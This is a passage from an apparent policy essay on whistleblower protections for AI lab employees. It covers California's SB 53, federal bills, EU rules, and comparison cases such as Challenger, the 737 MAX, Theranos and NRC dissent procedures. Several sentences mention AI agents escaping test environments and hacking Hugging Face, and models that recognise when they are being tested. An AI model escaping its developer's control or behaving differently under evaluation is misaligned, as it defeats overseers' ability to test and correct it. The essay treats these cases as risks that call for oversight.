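Going to a reporter is much riskier. Boeing dismissed two auditors who spoke to a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect disclosures to the media. If a researcher reported to an agency first and then went to the media, the company still couldn't punish the researcher for the report, but it could say that it was punishing the leak. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official, but not to a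 journalist, in order to report a suspected violation of the law.

Some recipients of a disclosure are harder to classify under section 1102.5. A director might count as someone with authority over the researcher, though a court could disagree, especially if the director sat only on the board of a parent nonprofit. An outside evaluator such as METR is neither the researcher's supervisor nor a government agency, so having talked to one did not by itself protect the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026.

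### Dangers that break no law

Section 1102.5 would do little for a colleague who accepts that the company ran the promised test but thinks it should have spent two more weeks on it. No general American law specifies how much testing a model needs, so the colleague has no violation to report, even if the danger is greater than the one the researcher found.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, illustrate this problem with the attack on Hugging Face. They imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that the model could escape from its test environment and warned a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees.

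California later accused OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. If the state is right, an employee who objected beforehand might have been reporting a violation of the law. But section 1102.5 requires reasonable cause to suspect a violation at the time of the report, and an engineer could hardly have been expected to see an unsafe test as a public nuisance months before the attorney general made that argument.

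Legal protection also depends on where the employee works. New York protects workers, including contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it threatens only one person. Someone in an AI developer's New York office may therefore be protected for reporting a risk when a teammate in San Francisco would not be.

### What SB 53 added

SB 53 helps whistleblowers partly by creating more violations for them to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists several that any employee can now report under section 1102.5. A large developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, ignore its own safety framework, or release a new model without a report on its risks. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours if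 people are in imminent danger. Before SB 53, an employee who knew that a company's published safety claims were false often had no obvious law to cite.

These duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the stricter duties apply only if the company also has annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both conditions. More companies probably meet both now, because OpenAI's rivals have trained larger models.

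#### Covered employees and catastrophic risks

SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only from covered employees, whom the California Legislature defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That clearly includes someone who tests models for the ability to help build biological weapons. It might also include a security engineer who protects the model weights, since some thefts of weights count as critical safety incidents. A product manager who overhears that the tests went badly is probably not covered. The Institute for Law & AI expects the courts may have to decide who is covered in unclear cases, so employees in those cases can't know in advance whether the law applies to them.

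A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

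A warning that a model might cause 40 deaths would therefore not qualify. Neither would a warning that criminals could direct it to attack hospitals across a country, because a human would be in charge. Separate accidents that together killed hundreds might not qualify either, since no single incident would be large enough.

Probability makes the threshold even harder to apply. Suppose a covered employee thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model will help somebody kill 10,000 people. That is an average of 100 deaths, and most safety engineers would take it very seriously. But the law gives no figure for how likely a "material" risk must be, so a company's lawyers could argue that 1 percent is too speculative. The employee would have to guess whether a court would agree before deciding whether to speak.

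SB 53's definitions did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the harm reaches the catastrophic threshold some other way.

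#### The anonymous channel and reports to directors

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

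The quarterly reports to directors may be the most useful part of SB 53. In 2023, OpenAI's directors depended on the chief executive for information, and one of them learned about the test in India through a chance conversation. Under SB 53, directors should hear about a formal complaint even if the chief executive doesn't want them to. But they might hear too late, because a company can release a model in the three months between reports.

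An anonymous report may not stay anonymous in a small team, since only four or five people may have known about a skipped test, for example. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from working out who made a report. The law lets covered employees use the anonymous reporting channel in good faith, but it protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. An employee who reports a sincere but poorly supported worry may therefore have no claim if the company identifies and punishes them.

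Covered employees can also report outside the company, through a hotline run by the state attorney general. State law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, and it exempts reports by covered employees from public records requests. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger if nobody has broken a law.

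#### Remedies

An employee who sues for retaliation, such as dismissal, must show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues and must consider whether the dismissal will frighten other employees into silence. If the employee wins, the company may have to pay their lawyers' fees.

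The burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. When outsiders can't tell who is right, as here, the party with the burden of proof is at a serious disadvantage. But SB 53 moves the burden only for protected reports. Child safety is not among the catastrophic risks it covers, so someone in this position would have to show that they had reported a violation of the law.

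The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating and up to $1 million for violating SB 53's transparency rules. Both sums are small for a company with billions in revenue. A lawsuit by a dismissed researcher who lost valuable unvested shares could cost much more, so it is probably a greater concern for the company than a state fine.

### The late amendments to SB 53

Wiener had tried to pass a stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protections as one of the main ways to make AI developers more transparent. SB 53 was meant to put that advice into practice, and legislators narrowed it shortly before the final votes.

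*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, describes amendments to the bill. Legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions because the amendments appeared only late the week before.

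Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards. Excluding contractors may be the worst of these changes. AI developers often hire outside specialists to attack a model and look for dangerous abilities, so a person who finds a problem may have no protection under SB 53 or section 1102.5. A company can also end a contractor's engagement, which attracts less attention than dismissing an employee.

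There is a reasonable case for a narrower law. People whose job is to assess catastrophic risks are likely to make better-informed reports, and an attorney general's office with few AI specialists could struggle with hundreds of weak ones. Covering fewer people also limits how many have a legal right to take confidential details out of the company. The veto of SB 1047 also showed that a stronger bill could fail and protect nobody. According to the committee, legislators narrowed SB 53 in response to its opponents, who included technology trade groups, while Anthropic supported the bill.

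These arguments support limiting who can report an uncertain danger more than they support excluding contractors. The definition of a covered employee favours informed reporters, and a contractor whose whole job is to test models for dangerous abilities is one. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the law but welcomed its internal channel and the requirement to tell employees about their rights. AIWI found that many insiders did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system, so a workplace notice could help more than one might expect.

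### Has anyone used it?

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and there is no public count of the reports employees have made under it. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about these reports every year, starting on January 1, 2027. This will include only what covered employees told the attorney general, not complaints that stayed inside a company. A low number could mean that companies are behaving well, or that employees are afraid to report, don't know about the hotline, or think their concern falls below the law's threshold.

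Other states have copied parts of SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) mentions similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Congress could override these state laws. A House draft from June proposed preempting state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft from September would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

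Such a law would probably leave section 1102.5 in place, because that section is an ordinary employment law that applies to restaurants as much as to AI developers. But our researcher would still lose protection if SB 53's duties disappeared, because skipping the test would then break a promise rather than a legal duty to follow the framework.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect people who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that might let somebody steal an advanced AI system, or a company's failure to "appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. An employee who wanted two more weeks of testing before a model's release would be protected for reporting the release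 if they had reasonable grounds to think that going ahead after so little testing was such a failure. A general belief that the industry is moving too fast would not be specific enough.

The bill covers contractors and former workers. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress, whereas SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority", which might not include Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could take the case to a federal jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. A company could not use an employment contract to make people give up these rights or take their claim to private arbitration first.

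An employer could fairly object that people will argue endlessly over what counts as an "appropriate" response, and that a manager might hesitate to discipline anyone who has ever complained about a risk. But courts have long experience with the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in cases brought by federal employees. Under the bill, the company would also still decide whether to launch, though it would have to tolerate an employee's objection.

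Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the committee responsible for labour. Its original sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats. Twenty-two groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, later wrote to the labour committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By early December Congress had enacted neither bill.

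### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, to reports of breaches of the Act. Under the Act's timetable, this protection began on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office had already opened an encrypted tool for anonymous reports in November 2025.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so skipping a test could well breach it. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it, which could help someone who thinks a company ran a test so badly that it was worthless.

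The directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, shareholders, board members and job applicants. It also protects relatives who might suffer at work because of a report, which would be valuable around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI. And it protects people who go to the press when the authorities fail to act in time, when the public is in imminent danger, or when they have good reason to expect that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or a cover-up.

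Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so our researcher in San Francisco would probably gain little from it. British law covers Google DeepMind's London employees. It protects reports that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law, and allows disclosures to the press under strict conditions.

### The July 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements

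A legal right to report is of little use to an employee whose contract appears to forbid it. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for reporting. They also alleged that the non-disparagement terms had no exception for reports of securities violations.

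The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. An employer can break the rule through the wording of a contract, even one it never enforces. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges that its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

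OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. Grassley wrote to Altman about the agreements. The SEC does not seem to have brought a public case over the complaint, but it often closes inquiries without comment, so this doesn't show that it found the contracts acceptable.

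A contract that makes whistleblowers give up any award can hurt even those who never expected one, because it can leave them unable to hire a lawyer who would have worked for a share of the award.

### Who exposes fraud, and what a reward changes

The best-known evidence on rewards comes from a study by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales of 216 alleged corporate frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004. No single group dominated in exposing them. Employees exposed about 17 percent and the media 13 percent, while auditors and the SEC, whose job was to catch fraud, exposed only 10 percent and 7 percent. The study also found that most named employee whistleblowers lost their jobs or had their responsibilities changed.

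The researchers also found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent in other industries. American health care companies bill the government for much of their work, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive up to 30 percent of the money it recovers. The researchers found no sign that these rewards had produced a flood of frivolous lawsuits.

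This is suggestive, but health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. A billing clerk can see that a hospital charged for an operation it never performed, while only a few executives may be able to see an accounting fraud at an energy company. Still, the gap is large, and it fits what the whistleblowers in the study had to lose, since few people will risk a career without a reward.

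Dodd-Frank introduced similar rewards for securities cases. The SEC pays a whistleblower 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. The SEC has paid more than $2 billion since the programme began, including $279 million to one person in 2023. If an employee reports internally first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the date of the internal report as the date they reported to it. Under *Digital Realty*, however, Dodd-Frank does not protect them from retaliation until they go to the SEC.

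### Would rewards suit AI safety?

Neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers a reward. Our researcher could already get one in a few situations, such as when a company lies to investors about its tests or sells a model to the government under a contract that required the test it skipped.

A share of SB 53's fines would be far too small to matter. Suppose the researcher sees a 50 percent chance of losing $2 million in equity by speaking out, which is an average loss of $1 million. Suppose also that a report has a 25 percent chance of leading to a fine, and that the reward is 20 percent of the fine. These figures are invented, but they show the scale of the problem. The fine needed to cover the average loss is

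$1 million / (0.25 × 0.20) = $20 million.

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the average reward for a fine of that size would be $50,000. Under the SEC's rules, a single $1 million fine would not qualify for a reward, because penalties must exceed $1 million.

Legislators could raise the fines, but a reward based on fines would still arrive late. A regulator usually has to prove a violation first, which can take years, while an AI developer may release the untested model next week. A reward that grows with the fine also gives people some reason to wait until the violation gets worse. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, but a delay of a few months, tolerable in an accounting case, might be disastrous with a dangerous model.

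Rewards also attract weak reports. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. An agency with a handful of AI specialists could not sort through nearly that many. The public might also trust a whistleblower less if they stood to make millions. Daniel Kokotajlo's warning was persuasive partly because he was prepared to lose money by giving it.

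A better design might pay whistleblowers a fixed sum, or replace the equity they lost, once a regulator confirms that their information is true and useful. The regulator could then pay soon after stopping a launch, without waiting for a fine. This would suit claims that an investigator can check, such as a skipped test, a falsified result or an incident that the company hid from the state. The scheme would need funding and officials with enough expertise to recognise a useful report.

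No such reward scheme would work well for the colleague who wanted two more weeks. If the company releases the model and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell whether the warning was mistaken or the company was lucky, so a regulator would have no good basis for paying. A law that stopped the company from firing that colleague for asking would help them much more.

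## How dissent surfaced in spaceflight, aviation, blood testing and nuclear power

Engineers in older industries have also asked for delays that others were free to refuse. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, asked NASA to wait for warmer weather. NASA launched Challenger the next morning. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

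### Challenger

Each booster consisted of several segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after each flight, so engineers could see how well the seals had held. After the coldest launch up to then, in January 1985, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol found black soot between the main seals and their backups. Thiokol calculated that the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Boisjoly suspected that cold made the rubber too stiff to seal quickly.

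That July Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. On another flight, a main seal in a booster's nozzle had failed completely and gas had eaten into the backup. In the memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, Boisjoly wrote that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol had a team working on the problem, but he complained that it was unofficial.

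Some NASA managers knew too, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission. Since 1982 NASA had listed the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying with an unresolved problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

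#### The teleconference

Forecasters expected about 26 degrees at launch time on January 28. On a teleconference the evening before, Lund recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53 degrees. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

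They had some grounds for doubt. A booster launched at 75 degrees also had soot behind its seal. When somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, though he had been trying to get the data since October.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with a sketch and photographs until they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend the launch. Lund later told the Presidential Commission that Thiokol normally had to show that its motor was ready, but that evening felt it had to prove the motor would fail, and couldn't do so with certainty.

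When the call resumed, Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke. Boisjoly thought he had already done all he could.

Reinartz decided not to take the matter higher. Around 11:30 that night, he and Mulloy phoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships, which faced rough seas, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy considered the seals a booster problem that managers at his level had resolved, and said they settled many problems without telling Aldrich. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree limit.

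The engineers had a stronger case than their charts showed, because the charts concentrated on flights with damaged seals. When the Commission compared all 24 earlier launches, it found damage after every launch below 61 degrees, but after only four of the 21 warmer ones. NASA had wanted a number, and someone might have calculated one from these flights in a day. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31 degrees. They put it at 13 percent or more, and thought that waiting for 60 degrees would have cut it to about 2 percent.

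#### How the argument became public

Richard Cook, a NASA budget analyst, leaked internal warnings about the seals to The New York Times, which published them on February 9. The next day, at a closed hearing, NASA officials described the discussion with Thiokol without making clear that the company had first advised against launching. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, stood up and told the commissioners that it had. McDonald, Boisjoly and Thompson testified on February 14 and again on February 25, according to the hearing record of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986).

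Thiokol moved McDonald and Boisjoly to lesser roles. After members of Congress protested, the company put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Some colleagues shunned Boisjoly, who went on sick leave and never returned to the job. NASA created a new safety office and did not fly another shuttle until September 1988.

People still disagree about what went wrong inside NASA. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, recounts that the Commission thought managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed their rules but grown used to damaged seals because shuttles kept coming back safely. If she is right, better protection for whistleblowers would not have saved Challenger, because the managers on the call heard the warning and sincerely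 disagreed. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of a damaged wing.

### Boeing's 737 MAX and the directors' duty to monitor safety

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

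In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, the MAX's chief technical pilot, told a colleague that the software was "running rampant" in a simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, wrote to the head of the programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes, and urged him to halt production.

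These messages were about different things, although after the crashes it was easy to read them as one long ignored warning. The engineer asked a question, and Boeing kept the single-sensor design. Forkner confided in a colleague instead of telling the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that he had been describing a faulty simulator. Pierson took his concern to the chief executive and then, before the second crash, to the board, but it was about the factory, which the official crash investigators did not blame.

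Forkner's messages became public in October 2019, during congressional and criminal investigations. Boeing released more messages in January 2020, including one in which an employee wrote that "clowns" had designed the aircraft. The evidence about the directors came from Boeing shareholders.

#### What the minutes left out

Delaware lets shareholders with a credible reason to suspect wrongdoing inspect some of a company's records before they sue, without waiting for discovery. Boeing handed over more than 630,000 pages under this law, including board minutes. Pension funds then sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to monitor safety.

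This duty comes from a 1996 case, *Caremark*, and is very hard to breach. Directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, not if they were just careless or used bad judgement. Bad faith can mean making no real effort to set up a system for hearing about the company's central risks, or having a system and consciously ignoring serious warnings. The *Marchand* ruling on Blue Bell's ice cream applied the duty to food safety, and the Boeing shareholders argued that aircraft safety was just as central to Boeing.

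In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claim against Boeing's directors go ahead. The board's minutes mattered mostly for what they omitted, because at this early stage of a case a Delaware judge may infer that a discussion missing from the minutes never happened. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss it regularly, and had no rule for when managers had to report safety problems to directors. Fortune (2021) reported that Zurn dismissed the claims against executives and faulted the board for not making "any good faith effort" to oversee a safety reporting system.

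Zurn was deciding only whether the case could continue. In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors pointed out that she had seen a partial record and said they were confident that the full one would vindicate them. This was never tested at trial, because the parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety experience and an ombudsperson for employees' concerns. Zurn ruled on the settlement at a hearing in February 2022, transcribed in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022).

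#### The second lawsuit

In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The next month, a group of experts convened by the FAA reported that Boeing employees still doubted whether they could raise concerns without retaliation. Two Ohio pension funds sued, and the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed their case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on August 13, 2026.

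This time the records showed that directors had received detailed reports on safety and manufacturing. The shareholders argued that the number of reports was itself a warning. Zurn instead agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* (2026), by Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, partners at the firm that defended Boeing. According to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), the board had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety.

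The two rulings suggest that a Delaware court could hold an AI developer's directors liable if they never set up a way to hear about dangerous test results. Directors who heard a researcher ask for two more weeks, discussed the request in good faith and released the model anyway would probably not be liable, even if the release went badly. In 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' inspection rights, mainly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so shareholders may find it harder to obtain an objection that exists only in a chat message.

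### Theranos

Theranos said it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, who worked there in their early twenties, saw its machines fail quality checks and give unreliable results. According to MassDevice, Cheung later testified that the company was also running tests on other manufacturers' equipment.

Cheung took her concerns to the company's president, Sunny Balwani, who asked what made her think she was qualified to judge this. She testified that he told her to process patients' samples "without question" if she wanted to stay. Shultz's grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, was on the board. Shultz warned him in 2014 and also complained, under a false name, to New York officials who ran a laboratory testing programme (Longreads, 2016). Cheung spoke to George Shultz as well.

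He believed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, instead. The board consisted largely of former statesmen and military officers, few of whom could evaluate a blood test, and Holmes controlled nearly all the shareholder votes. A director who believed the two employees could have asked for an outside test of the machines, but could not have outvoted her. The case suggests that access to a director is not enough, since few junior employees will have better access than Tyler Shultz did.

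Shultz and Cheung both left Theranos in the spring of 2014. The Wall Street Journal reporter John Carreyrou broke the story a year and a half later. He told NPR that he could not have done so without Shultz, Cheung and the former laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff. Dark Daily quotes him calling the corroboration from Shultz and Cheung "absolutely critical". Theranos's lawyers pursued his sources before publication. Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence, and a stranger waiting outside Cheung's new workplace handed her a threatening letter.

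In September 2015, Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates American clinical laboratories. The Journal published its first article in October. CMS inspected the laboratory that autumn and, in its sanctions letter, described the visit as a "recertification and complaint survey", so it was partly routine and partly a response to a complaint. Fortune (2016) reported that in January 2016 the agency found practices that posed "immediate jeopardy to patient safety" and gave the company ten days to respond.

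That spring the Journal obtained the full 121-page inspection report, while the public got only a redacted version. A columnist at Fortune (2016) guessed that the leaker was an outraged official or a senior employee. By then people inside the regulator, the company or both were probably willing to help the press, which had not been true when two laboratory workers complained alone.

Theranos voided two years of results from its own machines. It later settled with CMS for a $30,000 penalty and agreed to stay out of laboratory work for two years, according to The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, and another jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both groups.

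### How the US nuclear regulator records disagreement

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, wanted AI developers to take the kind of care that nuclear plant operators do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has formal procedures that its own staff can use to disagree without resigning or leaking.

An employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who is asked to approve a draft document and thinks it is wrong can file a non-concurrence. Managers answer the written objection in writing, and both texts go with the draft to the official who decides whether to sign. After the agency has settled on a position, any employee can file a differing professional opinion. A small panel, usually including someone from a list the employee proposes, reviews it and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal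 and can ask the agency to publish the file. Employees can also take a concern to any manager under an open-door policy.

#### Michael Peck and the Diablo Canyon faults

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In 2011 the plant's owner reported that three nearby faults could shake the site harder than one of the earthquakes used in its design rules. Peck concluded that the plant was operating outside its licence. He filed a non-concurrence and then, in July 2013, a differing professional opinion, arguing that the reactors should shut down until the owner had shown they could withstand the shaking.

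The review panel disagreed, reasoning that the plant's licence already included the owner's analysis of a stronger earthquake on a larger fault. Peck thought this older analysis had used more lenient methods and could not replace the missing one. The Associated Press published his objection in August 2014, while it was still confidential. The next month the NRC's top manager rejected his appeal, and the agency released the file.

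Peck lost, but outsiders could read his argument alongside the agency's answer and see exactly where they disagreed. Outsiders have no such record of OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests in July 2026. But Peck waited about 14 months for a final answer, and the reactors kept running throughout. His objection also reached the public through a reporter before the agency published it.

#### Do the staff trust the procedures?

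Many staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appear unwilling to use its formal procedures for dissent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15 percent of NRC staff would raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and 53 percent said their co-workers would not use the non-concurrence process. In 2015, 13 percent said that fear of reprisal would stop them from disclosing a suspected violation of the law. The organisation is a longtime critic of the NRC, and the figures are more than a decade old. Some staff who would not use a particular procedure may also be willing to talk to their manager instead.

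NRC staff examined the problem in an internal study, which the agency released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). They concluded that perceptions of reprisal might keep employees from raising concerns, but that the data did not conclusively show widespread reprisal. They thought perception mattered as much as reality, because an employee who wrongly blames a bad review on a past objection will still warn colleagues not to object. The NRC blacked out survey results from people who had filed objections, because the group was so small that readers might have identified its members.

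In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), David Lochbaum, who had requested the study, treated it as proof of the fear that the NRC called unproven. He noted that the study's author had managed both dissent programmes for years and retired the month it circulated. The NRC's wording seems closer to what the data can support, but the study's findings are still poor for an agency that had been inviting dissent for decades.

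Written objections can be useful to people outside the agency long afterwards. In September 2026 two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, wrote to the NRC about its overhaul of 47 regulations. They asked for every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion on the changes, along with management's replies (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). AI developers have no such file for a legislator to request.

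### Where the comparison with AI developers holds and fails

People remember Boisjoly because Challenger broke up. If the chance of a catastrophic failure that morning was 13 percent, the shuttle had about a seven in eight chance of flying safely. If it had, his warning would have been just as reasonable, but his colleagues might have remembered him as an alarmist. Histories of disasters rarely mention engineers who objected before a launch that went well, or managers who quietly accepted an objection and fixed the fault. The famous cases can therefore show how a warning gets lost, but not how often warnings are right or how often speaking out works.

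| Case | Evidence of failure | Technical regulator | Agreed standard | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Soot and erosion on recovered boosters | None outside NASA | No temperature limit for the joint | Presidential commission |
| 737 MAX | Flight data and wreckage | FAA, which delegated much of its work to Boeing employees | Aircraft certification rules | National accident investigators and Congress |
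| Theranos | Failed quality checks | CMS | Federal laboratory rules | CMS inspectors |
| Diablo Canyon | Calculations, with no damage | NRC | The plant's licence | Panel inside the NRC |
| AI developers | Test results and incident logs | No US agency that licenses models | Mostly the company's own framework | No permanent body |

#### Evidence of failure

Boisjoly could show photographs of soot, and Cheung could watch a machine fail a quality check that any laboratory worker would understand. A researcher who thinks a future model might escape human control often has only an argument and some test results, and colleagues can disagree about what those results mean.

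This difference is easy to exaggerate. Boisjoly's photographs did not persuade his managers, because the dispute was about how a seal would behave at a temperature outside the range of earlier flights. AI safety researchers can face the same difficulty when they must predict how a model will behave in conditions they haven't tested. They can run a model thousands of times cheaply, whereas NASA had only 24 flights to study. But Jacob Coxon said that models can now recognise a test, so thousands of good results may be less reassuring than they look.

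AI developers also have real incidents to study. The attack on Hugging Face left records of what the agents did, and an employee who objected to resuming the tests could cite the July 4 server crash. Such an objection would resemble Boisjoly's more than a general warning about extinction does.

#### A regulator with technical staff

Cheung could write to an agency that had inspectors who knew how a laboratory should work and the power to shut down a bad one. The American government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models in 2026, but a researcher who wants to report a skipped test has no inspector to call under those controls. California's attorney general has a hotline but few AI specialists. The European Union's AI Office is closer to a technical regulator, because the AI Act lets it evaluate the most capable models and lets the European Commission restrict them.

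The FAA employed many engineers, but when it certified the 737 MAX, it still relied on Boeing for information about MCAS and let Boeing's own staff approve much of the design. AI regulators would probably depend even more on developers, because developers employ many of the people who understand the newest models.

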